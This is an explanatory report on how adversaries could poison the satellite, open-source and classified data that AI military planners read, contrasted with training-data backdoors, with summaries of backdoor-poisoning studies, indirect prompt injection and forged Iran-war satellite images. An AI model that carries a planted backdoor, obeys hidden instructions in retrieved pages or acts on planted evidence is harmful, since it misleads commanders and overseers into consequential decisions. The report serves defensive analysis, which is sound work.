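# Poisoning the intelligence and open-source data that AI military planners rely on

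## What an AI strategic planner reads and who can write to it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort the information that reaches a headquarters and, increasingly, to suggest how to respond. An AI strategic planner is a system that assesses a military situation and proposes or chooses courses of action at the level of a theatre of war or a whole country. Its output depends on its inputs, which include satellite pictures, radar tracks, intercepted signals, news reports, social media posts and military manuals. Input poisoning means planting false material in the sources a planner reads while in use. Unlike tampering with the data a model learns from, it leaves the model unchanged, but it may still let an adversary change the plan.

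How far poisoning could work depends first on which sources a planner draws on and who can add to them.

### Planners and decision-support systems

Most existing systems do less than a strategic planner would. They are decision-support systems, software that gathers and analyses data for a human commander, who still makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such software back to the 1970s, when it ran on intricate decision trees; newer versions learn patterns from data. The software turns raw intelligence into a picture of the situation, and can then generate, evaluate and rank courses of action.

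Ranking courses of action is already a kind of planning, so the line between systems that do this and strategic planners is blurry. A strategic planner handles larger questions (whether a country should mobilise, for example, rather than which gun should fire at which truck) and may choose the answer itself.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines a military decision-support system by six functions: it takes in data of all kinds, generates insights for particular users, lets users build their own displays, automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, shares its knowledge base, and connects directly to other military systems. The study's example of an insight for a combatant commander, the officer in charge of US forces in a whole region, is a notice of unusual adversary behaviour,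 with an assessment of the risk and suggestions for deterring it. A system that produces this is very nearly a strategic planner, with a human giving final approval. The example is only an illustration, though. The study's detailed case studies cover ammunition resupply and the scheduling of air strikes, and it leaves strategic planning to a later paper.

No public evidence shows that any military defers fully to an AI planner, so claims about how such a planner would behave are inferences from systems that leave a person in charge.

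### Systems in use and on order

The best documented of those systems is the US military's Maven Smart System, developed by the data-analysis company Palantir. It came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in April 2017. The journalist Katrina Manson recounts the programme's history in an interview (Hendrix 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*). The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with the system in August 2020, with middling results. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people in the corps were doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Every combatant command had licences by early 2026. In September a Pentagon official said the system had more than 100,000 users (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

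Maven's largest known test was Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Defence officials say Maven helped identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours and processes about 6 million pages of text a day. UA.News reports these figures in *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, citing Defense News. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, lists Maven's sources as satellites, data brokers, the military's own drones and sensors, and social media. Maven also incorporates Anthropic's language model Claude, which the military has used to speed up target analysis and simulate battlefield scenarios.

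Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes, which raises doubts about whether a person really decides. The rate does not prove that anyone approved recommendations without scrutiny, because teams work in parallel and planners prepare many targets long in advance. But an outsider can infer little about that scrutiny from a person's formal right to make the final decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy covers weapons but not decision-support systems. They attribute this omission to a flawed presumption about the role humans play.

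The language model inside Maven may change. In February 2026 the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic from federal contracting after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites reports that the military now relies more on OpenAI's models but still struggles to remove Claude from mission-critical systems. Switching models may have only a limited effect on input poisoning. Models differ in how readily they accept a false claim, but a replacement would draw on the same satellite pictures and social media feeds, including any false material planted in them.

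The Pentagon's GenAI.mil is a portal through which staff use commercial chatbots for everyday work, rather than a campaign planner. Material from the web can still enter a plan informally when an officer asks a chatbot to summarise the news for a briefing.

The public evidence on China consists mostly of intentions. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Several were for strategic-support software that would combine news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension, using "deep web crawling and big data mining". At least one was for help with "programmatic planning" in response to major events. The PLA also sought to merge the output of military, civilian and even foreign-owned satellites. According to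 the paper, the PLA hopes decision-support systems will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, which would be a reason to rely on them more than the Americans do.

These are requests, often with small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and they do not show that anything entered service. The originals have gone offline, and Probasco and colleagues withhold citations to individual documents, so readers cannot easily check the quotations.

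Patents give a little more detail about method. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future, describes a December 2024 patent application in which a state-owned Chinese defence institute proposed training a military language model on open-source, human, signals, geospatial and technical intelligence. A false report in that material would therefore count as training tampering, not input poisoning. A Chinese contractor also claims to have supplied the PLA with an open-source intelligence model built on DeepSeek, a Chinese family of language models. Haver warns that sellers have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Chinese military researchers sound less sure than the sellers. One team that built an intelligence model on Meta's Llama concluded that current language models produce too many fabrications for direct use in open-source work.

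### The path of a single report

No military has published a record of how a single report moves through such a system, so an example has to combine public information about several systems. Suppose that an enemy brigade has left its barracks and moved towards a border, or that someone wants to make it look as if it has.

In the collection stage, a satellite might photograph a column of vehicles, a resident might film it and post the clip, and a listening post might pick up radio traffic. Software then makes each record searchable. Image models identify the vehicles, while language software translates the resident's caption and extracts a place, a time and a unit. The PLA's requests cover this processing stage in detail, including extracting text from video and recognising logos. Each record becomes a short database entry, which can omit much of what might have made an analyst suspicious,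 such as odd shadows or an account opened last week, unless the designers took care to keep it.

The entry then goes into storage. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a knowledge base that the system updates in near real time from both structured data and unstructured documents. Defense Daily's *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity Is Top Priority* describes how militaries separate their classified "high side" from their unclassified "low side" and control transfers between them. The resident's clip starts on the low side and the radio intercept on the high side, so one of them has to be transferred before the planner can use both.

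When a staff officer asks whether the border is quiet, the system searches a document store or the web and passes what it finds to a language model. This step is called retrieval, and the model needs it because its training stopped at some date. Haver summarises an August 2024 article in the PLA's official newspaper that makes the same point, comparing large models to encyclopaedias that depend on fresh intelligence to judge a battlefield. Search software typically selects documents that match the question, without checking whether they are true.

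Fusion combines reports from several sources into one assessment. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation as bringing together satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Palantir claims it can alert an operator when the data meet a rule the operator has set. One of the Chinese requests is for automatic correlation of intelligence by target location. A system that did this would merge the photograph, the clip and the intercept, which all point to the same stretch of road, into a single statement that the brigade has moved.

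From there the system generates options, such as reinforcing the border, issuing a warning, sending a drone for another look, or waiting. A decision-support system gives the commander a ranked list of these options, while a planner with full authority would carry out the top one. Software of this type can also draft situation updates and orders. Because it also takes in briefings and orders, the brigade's supposed move may re-enter the store as part of an official-looking report.

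### Who can write to each source

A classification marking shows who may see an item, but the risk of poisoning depends on who could have influenced its contents. An adversary who cannot see a top-secret satellite image can still affect it by choosing what to park in the field.

Anyone can write to the open web. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's table of inputs lists social media feeds and material pulled straight from the internet alongside radar and weather reports. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, US military planners have come to depend on these online sources to understand civilian populations and follow adversary narratives, but AI agents are now filling them with synthetic content. Haver believes the PLA is likely also concerned that foreign services will use generative AI to mislead its analysts with convincing fakes.

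Commercial suppliers can write to the feeds they sell. Open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public or commercially available material, includes these feeds as well as the free web, although fewer parties handle the feeds. The US military also buys from such suppliers. In *US military bought commercial satellite images of alleged narco airstrips*, Novelly (2026) reports on purchases that also covered the Chinese fleet.

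The Chinese firm MizarVision shows how opaque a purchased feed can be. Founded in 2021 and based in Hangzhou, it holds the certification that suppliers to the PLA need. It uses AI to label aircraft, ships and missile defences in satellite images, and adds public tracking signals that ships (AIS) and aircraft (ADS-B) broadcast themselves. Before and during the Iran campaign, it posted detailed inventories of American bases. FlightGlobal's *Chinese intelligence company tracking US military assets during Iran operations* reports that the company followed a US patrol aircraft from Bahrain to a part of the Arabian Sea where the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln was operating, and concluded that the aircraft was probably there to protect the ship.

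MizarVision does not disclose its data sources or its clients. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* found pictures that appeared to come from the Western providers Vantor and Airbus. Vantor says it sells nothing to Chinese entities, and a third provider, Planet Labs, denies that MizarVision is a client. One American analyst thinks MizarVision buys much of its imagery from China's Jilin satellites. A buyer of the finished product therefore gets labels on a picture of uncertain origin, plus tracks that depend on what the crews of ships and aircraft chose to broadcast. At least three parties could have altered the result (the image provider, MizarVision, and anyone with a transmitter), and the buyer has a contract only with MizarVision.

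A supplier can also change a feed by omitting data. In April the Trump administration asked American companies to withhold imagery of the Middle East, and Planet Labs restricted access to imagery dating back to 9 March, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*.

The value of MizarVision's output is disputed. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* on its sanctions against the firm says that it "published open-source images detailing U.S. military activity". IBTimes UK relays an ABC News report that US defence intelligence officials believed Iran's Revolutionary Guards were using the data to plan strikes. Iran later attacked some of the bases in the posts, but large American air bases are obvious targets even without MizarVision's data. Other officials and former analysts told the Inquirer that the firms may be overselling themselves. No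 public source shows that MizarVision supplies data to a PLA planner or that anyone has planted false material through it.

Anyone who acts in front of a military's sensors can influence what they record. An adversary can do this without a password, by moving a vehicle, covering it with a net or switching on a radio. One PLA request for software to see through the camouflage on personnel suggests that the Chinese military expects such behaviour. Human intelligence is also partly open to outsiders, because a cleared officer types the report but an informant supplies its contents.

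Only cleared staff can write to the remaining material: the positions of a military's own units, its fuel and ammunition returns, orders, briefings and planning papers. An adversary would need an insider or a network intrusion to reach it. The material can still be inaccurate. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the US Army's logistics reports have a reputation for gaps and errors. The number of people who can write to it is also growing. The Marine Corps used to confine Maven to selected units on one classified network. Now all its commands can have accounts on any network they are authorised to use, and Marines file their situation reports through a Maven application, so many of the people who read Maven's data also add to it.

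### Mixing open and classified data

Few militaries will limit their AI planners to their own classified sources, though a cautious one could. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026; reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire) explains that decision-support systems generally work better with more data, which pushes militaries to combine military and intelligence sources with commercial and public ones. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the same pressure as a loop in which a richer knowledge base supports better tools, and users who see what the tools can do ask for more sources.

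Open data can fill gaps in what sensors collect. A satellite can follow a freighter across an ocean without revealing who owns the cargo, which a company register or a shipping notice might show. But each added source also lets more people influence what the system reads. To deceive a system that uses only classified sensors, an adversary has to stage something for those sensors to detect. If the system also reads the web, the adversary can try a web page first. As an example of the danger, Bresnick and Probasco describe a Chinese commercial ship that the US military nearly boarded after an AI system with access to signals intelligence and open data led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. They do not claim that anyone planted the evidence.

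Using more sources should make deception harder, as long as the sources are independent and the system keeps track of which claim came from where. For example, a satellite picture of an empty road can contradict a forged post about a brigade on the move. More sources help much less with questions that sensors cannot settle, such as what a government intends or how a population feels, and a strategic planner faces these questions more often than a targeting cell does.

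Convenience may further increase the share of web and commercial data that an AI planner reads. In both of their case studies, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the main obstacle was access to the military's own data, much of which is in slides and spreadsheets at individual units. If that holds more widely, web and commercial feeds will often be the easiest sources to connect because they already arrive in digital form. They are also the easiest for outsiders to write to.

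## How poisoning a planner's inputs differs from tampering with its training

An adversary who can post to the web may be able to attack an AI planner in two ways. Input poisoning puts false information into the material the planner reads, so a sound model can reason well and still reach a false conclusion. Training tampering alters the data, labels or process from which a model learns, so the model behaves differently even when its evidence is accurate. Many writers call both "data poisoning", but an attacker needs different access for each, and a defender has to repair them differently.

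### The same lie by both routes

Suppose the enemy brigade from the earlier example is still in its barracks, and its commanders want the other side's planner to place it at the border. To poison the inputs, they drive a few trucks along the border road when a satellite is due overhead, and an accomplice posts an old clip of a convoy, labelled with today's date. The software correctly identifies the trucks, summarises the caption and merges the two reports, and the planner recommends moving reserves to the border. Every step has worked as designed, and a human staff with the same reports might have given the same advice. But one clear picture of the full barracks could expose the deception.

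To tell the same lie through training, the commanders would have to start before the model's developer collected its data, perhaps a year or more earlier. They would not yet know which day mattered, so they could not plant the brigade's position on that day, but they could plant a lasting falsehood, such as a fictitious permanent base near the border. Or they could try to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger activates. The planner might then place the brigade at the border whenever a certain phrase appeared in its sources, whatever the satellite images showed.

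Both versions are hypothetical. The invented base shows that tampering with training can change what a model treats as fact as well as how it acts, so dividing the attacks by whether they change behaviour or beliefs does not quite work. Where the falsehood is stored is a more reliable distinction. Training tampering puts it in the model's weights, the numbers the model learned, while input poisoning puts it in a document, picture or database entry that the model reads. One way to tell them apart is to give the same material to a second, independently trained model. If that model reaches the same false conclusion, the fault is probably in the material.

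### The two attacks compared

| | Input poisoning | Training tampering |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The evidence in front of the model | The model's weights |
| Access needed | Any source that the planner reads | The data, labels or process that a developer trains with |
| Timing | Hours to weeks before the decision | Often months or years before it |
| Who is affected | Anyone who relies on the planted item | Everyone who uses the model, although a backdoor appears only with its trigger |
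| How long it lasts | Until staff remove the item, better evidence outweighs it or it goes out of date | Until someone retrains or replaces the model, although further clean training may weaken it |
| How defenders find it | By tracing a conclusion to its sources and checking them | By inspecting the training data or searching for a trigger that ordinary tests miss |
| How they repair it | Delete the item and everything derived from it, then run the assessment again | Retrain on clean data or switch to another model |
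| Whether a more capable model helps | Sometimes, if the planted evidence contains contradictions | Size has not helped in published tests on language models |

The entries for input poisoning mostly follow from the definition of the attack. Several entries for training tampering are based on experiments, mostly with models much smaller than those a military would buy.

Neither repair can substitute for the other. Replacing Claude in Maven would not clear false items from the feeds, and it might not remove a backdoor if the developers of both models had collected the same poisoned web pages.

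More capable models should be somewhat better at detecting planted inputs. One might notice, for example, that the trees are in full leaf in a clip supposedly filmed in January. But an adversary who expects a capable model will try to remove such contradictions. If the planted evidence is consistent, better reasoning will lead the planner more reliably to the conclusion the adversary intended, and only evidence the adversary did not control can protect against this.

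### How much poisoned training data an attacker needs

Developers of language models collect much of their training text from the public web, so outsiders can try to add to it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two affordable ways to do this. The first exploits datasets that are only lists of web addresses, because the content at an address can change after the list is compiled. An attacker who buys an expired domain on the list can supply new content to everyone who downloads the dataset later. The second targets sites such as Wikipedia, which developers copy as periodic snapshots. If an attacker edits a page just before a snapshot, the false text may survive in the copy even if volunteers soon correct the page. The paper also proposed low-overhead defences, so some of these openings may now be closed.

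Access to training data would be of little use to an attacker if poisoning a model took an enormous number of documents. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would mean millions of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments), and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

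The poisoned documents paired a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, with random text. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They measured this with perplexity, which is high when a model's output consists of improbable tokens, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training perplexity had risen by more than 200. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not dilute the effect. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training tokens.

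That is tiny compared with what an attacker might be able to insert. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used public training dataset.

The figure of 250, however, applies only to one simple behaviour in one set of experiments. *SilentCall* (2026) examined fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, as a way to implant a backdoor in an agent, a model that can use software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, whatever their share of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. In both studies, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, increasing the clean data from 1,000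 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

Making a model produce gibberish, as the study did, is also very different from making it produce a false assessment. Anthropic says the team chose gibberish because they could measure it directly in a newly trained model, without fine-tuning the model for a task. A commander would notice a page of random words immediately. An adversary might still want that result, since a planner that fails during a crisis is of little use, but it would not make the planner place the brigade at the border. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and that earlier work found more complex behaviours harder to implant. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov left out this uncertainty when it told defence readers that 250 documents could implant a backdoor in a language model "of any size".

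Souly and colleagues also left open whether post-training, which turns a new model into a useful assistant, would remove a backdoor. In a smaller experiment, they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, but they did not test realistic post-training. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) summarises earlier work by other researchers in which the effects of poisoning survived post-training when between 0.01% and 0.1% of the original data was poisoned.

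The most direct evidence on this point comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), in which Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, trained models on it and then turned them into agents with clean post-training. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. It survived post-training and worked better in larger models, with a success rate of 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Tests without the trigger did not reveal the backdoor. Before post-training, for example, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%.

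These rates make the attack look strong because Hu and colleagues counted it as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. That measure suits software that many people use all day. A planner may assess a particular crisis only a few times, so it would be less likely to misbehave during that crisis. Hu and colleagues also used about 100 million poisoned tokens, more than 200 times what Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. The largest model still misbehaved some of the time when Hu's team reduced the share of poisoned tokens to one in 200,000.

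The study's more effective poison was ordinary prose that stated a false rule, and the models later acted on the rule in settings that the documents had never shown. So training can implant something like a belief, which is closer to the invented base near the border than gibberish is. But the rule was about computer commands. Nobody in these studies implanted a false military fact and then checked whether a model held on to it when current reports contradicted it.

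### Poisoning a military image detector

Planners also depend on image models, where the published results are less favourable to the attacker. In *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tried to implant a backdoor in software that detects military vehicles in images. They assembled 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, then added a small coloured patch to some of the training images and changed the labels so that the detector would learn to classify anything near the patch as a military truck. An enemy could later attach a printed patch to a real tank or building.

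The attack required altering a large share of the training images. With 20% altered, the success rate never exceeded 10% in the one model tested. At 30%, the highest success rates were 28.9% for an older detector, YOLOv3, and 39.4% for a newer one, YOLOv10. At 40%, the rate for YOLOv3 reached 52.2%, but the detector's overall score on clean images fell from 94.2 to 71.5, which its developers would probably notice. Even these success rates may overstate the backdoor's effect. The poisoned detectors often misclassified clean images about as frequently as patched ones, so some of the apparent successes may reflect a worse detector.

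Liezenga and colleagues warn that their dataset is small and not very realistic, and the same attack had done better on larger civilian datasets. Since 30% of this set is at most about 440 images, the attacker's main difficulty may be getting access to a private military dataset rather than producing enough images. But militaries often start from public datasets and ready-made models, which gives outsiders an earlier chance to interfere. The team also built a screening tool that looks for unusual areas in an image. Given one patched image and one clean one, it would rate the patched image as more suspicious about 94% to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset.

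A backdoor in a detector would reach the rest of the planner as a false input. If a patch triggers the backdoor and the detector labels a tank as a truck, the language model receives a database entry for a truck and reasons correctly from it. The fault is in the detector's training, but the staff who run the planner see only a wrong report from one of their sources. Deleting that report would not stop the detector from making the same mistake the next time the patch appeared.

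### Where prompt injection and evasion fit

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks partly by the stage at which they occur. It reserves the term "data poisoning" for the training stage, so it has no single name for what this section calls input poisoning, parts of which appear under evasion and indirect prompt injection.

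In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model misreads it, though the change may look harmless to a person. The taxonomy mentions stop signs that an image model took for speed-limit signs. A military version might be a painted pattern that makes a detector miss a launcher. Like other input poisoning, this does not change the model's weights. It differs from an ordinary decoy because it exploits a flaw in the model. An inflatable tank can fool both a person and a model because it looks like a tank. The painted pattern fools only the model, so an analyst who looks at the picture is more likely to catch it than to catch a good decoy.

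*Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a thesis by a US Marine Corps major, was an early military attempt to compare evasion with the poisoning of training data. Strom ran both attacks on simple classifiers with simulated data because he could find no framework for judging which was stronger. The threat he considered was autonomous weapons on the battlefield, whereas a strategic planner also processes text, which exposes it to prompt injection.

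Prompt injection uses text that a language model follows as an instruction. It works because these models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a source document can act as a command. In the indirect form, the attacker alters something the planner will read, without ever contacting the planner. Vassilev and colleagues call this ability "resource control". For example, a web page about the border might contain a hidden instruction to leave the brigade out of the summary. Researchers have used such attacks to suppress sources or make a model summarise them wrongly.

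The taxonomy also classifies false documents in a retrieval system's store as indirect prompt injection, whether or not they contain instructions. For a planner, the distinction between false information and injected instructions matters. A false report that the brigade has moved contains no instructions, so a filter that strips instructions out of web pages would let it through, and a model trained never to follow instructions in its sources would still treat it as true. A prompt injection, in turn, does not have to contain a false claim about the world.

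Vassilev and colleagues note that, in research on predictive models such as image classifiers, backdoors are the only attacks that need control of both the training data and the later inputs, because the attacker has to supply the trigger. But the most effective trigger that Hu and colleagues tested was ordinary text that the victim's own computer would produce. It worked far better than an unusual string that an attacker would have to plant (92.7% against 10.5% in the largest model). If the same were true of planners, an attacker might choose words bound to appear in a crisis and would not need access to the planner's inputs.

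The NIST taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, so it mostly leaves out plain deception, such as sending real trucks down a road to mislead a headquarters. A defence ministry that used the NIST categories as a checklist could complete it and still overlook this kind of deception.

Other authors use "data poisoning" more broadly. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), applies it to the manipulation of training sets, finished models and the stores of knowledge that models consult. ExecutiveGov's article likewise uses it for poisoned training documents, prompt injection and pro-Russian websites. Hershkovitz reasonably argues that these belong together because in each case an institution relies on material it does not control, and the person misled may never see the original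 manipulation. That may be enough for a policymaker deciding whether to worry, but someone who has to fix a planner also needs to know whether to correct a database or replace a model. The broad term also obscures timing. Hershkovitz warns of "dormant" poisoning that stays inactive until a crisis. A backdoor could remain inactive in a model for years, but a false report of a brigade's position is worthless within days.

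### Three borderline cases

The distinction depends on a clear boundary between what a model has learned and what it reads. Some designs blur that boundary.

Input poisoning can also corrupt later training if the poisoned intelligence is archived and reused. Suppose nobody discovers the false report about the brigade, and two years later a developer trains the next planner on the archive. The report poisoned the first planner's inputs, and it now has the effect of tampering with the next planner's training, even if the adversary never intended this. Training on intelligence is plausible, since the Chinese patent application that Haver describes proposed it. According to Anthropic, attackers' main difficulty has been getting their material into a training set, but here the victim's own collection system would do it for them.

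A single report would probably have little effect, given that 100 documents were too few even to make a model produce gibberish. But the archive may also contain briefings, summaries and assessments that repeat the claim. If the developer uses old assessments as examples of correct answers, the new planner could learn that a few trucks and one video clip are enough to establish that a brigade has moved. It would then apply this low standard to other brigades and borders, and deleting the original report would no longer help. This is an inference from how training works, not a published result.

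The second case is a planner that keeps notes from one session to the next, as some agents do. If the planner writes "brigade moved to the border on 3 May" in its notes, its weights have not changed, so this is still input poisoning. But it can last almost as long as tampering, because staff who delete the false clip may leave the note in place, and the note may not record where the claim came from. The repair is still much easier than retraining, provided staff can read the notes and see which sources each one rests on.

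The boundary is less clear for a system that keeps learning from its users. Hershkovitz counts the case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as data poisoning because, in 2016, users quickly changed its behaviour through conversation. Restoring such a system's earlier weights can show where the damage is. If that undoes the damage, the users had changed the model, but if the damage returns as soon as the system reloads its stored conversations, the fault is in its memory.

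The third case is web text that a planner retrieves today and a developer trains on later. Hershkovitz points out that articles from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, can reach a language model through a search or through a future training set. The attacker does not have to choose between these routes or know which one will work. The training route hardly matters for a claim about the brigade's position on a single day, because the claim will be out of date before any model learns it. It matters more for claims that stay current, such as where the brigade is based or how its army usually prepares for an attack.

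A lasting claim could be harder to dislodge if it reaches the planner through both its training data and its searches than if it arrives through only one. If the model had learned from a planted page that the brigade has a base near the border, and a search then returned the same page, the model's background knowledge would seem to confirm the search result. That would be circular reporting, in which one original claim returns through several channels and is counted as several. An analyst who checked only the planner's listed sources would find the web page but miss the copy in the model's weights.

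## False evidence in satellite imagery

People tend to trust satellite pictures more than web pages, partly because so few organisations can put a camera in orbit. In *Fact check* (2026), an investigation by the German broadcaster DW, the open-source analyst Brady Africk calls this a mistake. Forging a satellite picture does not require a satellite, though people assume that a picture that is complicated to take must also be hard to fake.

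An adversary can stage the scene on the ground, forge the image file, or falsify the information attached to it, such as its date, coordinates and labels. Each method requires different access, and a check that detects a forged file may not detect a staged scene.

### The scene on the ground

The commanders in the earlier example, who want their brigade to appear at the border while it is still in its barracks, need to control the ground and know roughly when satellites pass overhead. They can often work out the timing because orbits are regular. They might line the border road with inflatable tanks and throw nets over the real vehicles in the barracks. To hide a real move, the brigade could drive between passes and park under cover during them.

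An image detector would probably report a good decoy as the real thing. It compares shapes and textures with its training examples, then returns a label, a position and a confidence score. An inflatable tank might come out as "tank, 0.9" because the score reflects only how closely the object resembles the tanks in the training pictures. Camouflage nets cause a less obvious error. If they hide the vehicles at a barracks, the detector finds none, and the database may record "none found", just as it would for an empty yard.

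Software that detects AI-generated pictures cannot expose a decoy, because a photograph of a decoy is authentic. Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture from microwave echoes, might. Fabric reflects microwaves differently from steel, although a careful deceiver can fit a decoy with metal reflectors. An aircraft painted on tarmac casts no shadow and should return little echo of its own. Repeated pictures also help, because a real brigade leaves tracks and attracts supply lorries, while a row of inflatables sits still. These expectations come from physics and from how detectors work, not from published trials of military software.

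### The image file

A forger who does not control the border road can falsify the satellite image of it instead. Posting a forgery online, in the hope that collection software picks it up, requires almost no access. Replacing an image in a supplier's archive requires an insider or a network intrusion, but the forgery then arrives under the supplier's name.

A forger can generate a whole picture or change part of a real one. Partial changes include pasting in material from another picture (splicing), duplicating something already in the picture (copy-move), and having a generative model fill in a chosen area (inpainting). An ordinary object detector has no category for forgeries, so it counts trucks added by a forger as real ones. A separate forgery detector can estimate whether the picture is authentic, though not very reliably.

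The most useful check is to compare the image with a second picture of the same place that the adversary has not handled, such as the supplier's original or a new photograph. Signing images at source would also make later changes easier to spot. Sometimes an object of the wrong size, such as a truck as long as a house, reveals a careless forgery. In *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026) made a small set of doctored pictures and matched the size of inpainted objects in metres, because cars, boats and aircraft have to be a certain size to look real.

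### Dates, coordinates and labels

The easiest deception may be to mislabel a real picture, which requires no change to the ground or the pixels. If the brigade held an exercise on the border road two years ago, its commanders could circulate a genuine picture of it with today's date. They would need to control only the caption, the file's metadata, a catalogue entry or a report based on the picture. An object detector would correctly count 40 trucks, and a forgery detector would correctly pass the picture as authentic, but the resulting database entry would wrongly place 40 trucks at the border today.

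An analyst could expose a misdated satellite image by finding the original in an archive or by checking whether any satellite was over the location at the stated time. Shadows show the sun's position, which narrows down the hour and season, and crops and building sites also help date the image. Most of these checks require the image itself, but an AI planner that receives only derived products, such as MizarVision's labels, may have only the word "bomber" and a pair of coordinates.

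Researchers have little public material for studying this problem. Arndt and colleagues compare five datasets of fake satellite pictures, and only their own, which contains 60 images, keeps map coordinates and details of how the satellite took each picture.

### Fake pictures from the 2026 Iran war

The best-known recent forgery combined an altered image with a false location. The Tehran Times, a state-aligned English-language newspaper, posted "before" and "after" pictures on X that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar destroyed by an Iranian drone. DW matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth capture of a US naval base in Manama, Bahrain, dated 10 February 2025. The "after" picture was an AI-altered version of the same capture. Buildings had changed shape, but a row of parked cars had not moved, according to Chopra (2026) in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*,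 a report for the news agency AFP. Cars are unlikely to be parked in identical positions a year later, after a drone strike. DW counted more than 950,000 views of the post, and Chopra puts the total across social media in the millions.

A second fake picture of the Qatar radar was easier to disprove. Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced on 28 February that they had completely destroyed the radar, an AN/FPS-132 that gives early warning of missiles. On 3 March an X account posted the picture, which showed a wrecked octagonal antenna. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, compared the picture with satellite views of the site, which show three circular antennas on a much larger rectangular building.

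Both fakes illustrated a claim that was at least partly true. Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war* relays a Financial Times analysis that found damage to the American system in Planet Labs imagery. DW adds that Iran had also attacked the base in Bahrain, and that verified satellite pictures show damage there. Software that tested the Tehran Times picture by searching for other reports of a strike might therefore have found some and rated the forgery as more credible. A headquarters that dismissed the claim on learning that the picture was fake would have made the opposite mistake and missed real damage. The forgery exaggerated the extent of the damage, which matters because a commander would plan differently around a damaged radar than a destroyed one.

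Another fake appeared to show that American and Israeli jets had bombed an aircraft painted on the ground in Iran, while the real planes were elsewhere. Chopra reports that the information-warfare analyst Tal Hagin flagged the picture, which had gibberish where its coordinates should have been. AFP also found SynthID in it, an invisible watermark that Google adds to pictures made with its AI tools. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* adds that Iran never confirmed using such decoys. The case shows only that someone forged a picture of a painted decoy, not that such decoys work. An AI planner that accepted the picture as real might start to classify real Iranian aircraft as painted decoys.

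Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* examined a similar forgery from April, which circulated days after a real attack on Ali Al Salem Air Base. The buildings in the image did not match any American base in Kuwait that the fact-checkers looked at, and the image also carried a SynthID watermark. Full Fact notes that the watermark cannot show whether AI generated the whole image or edited a real one.

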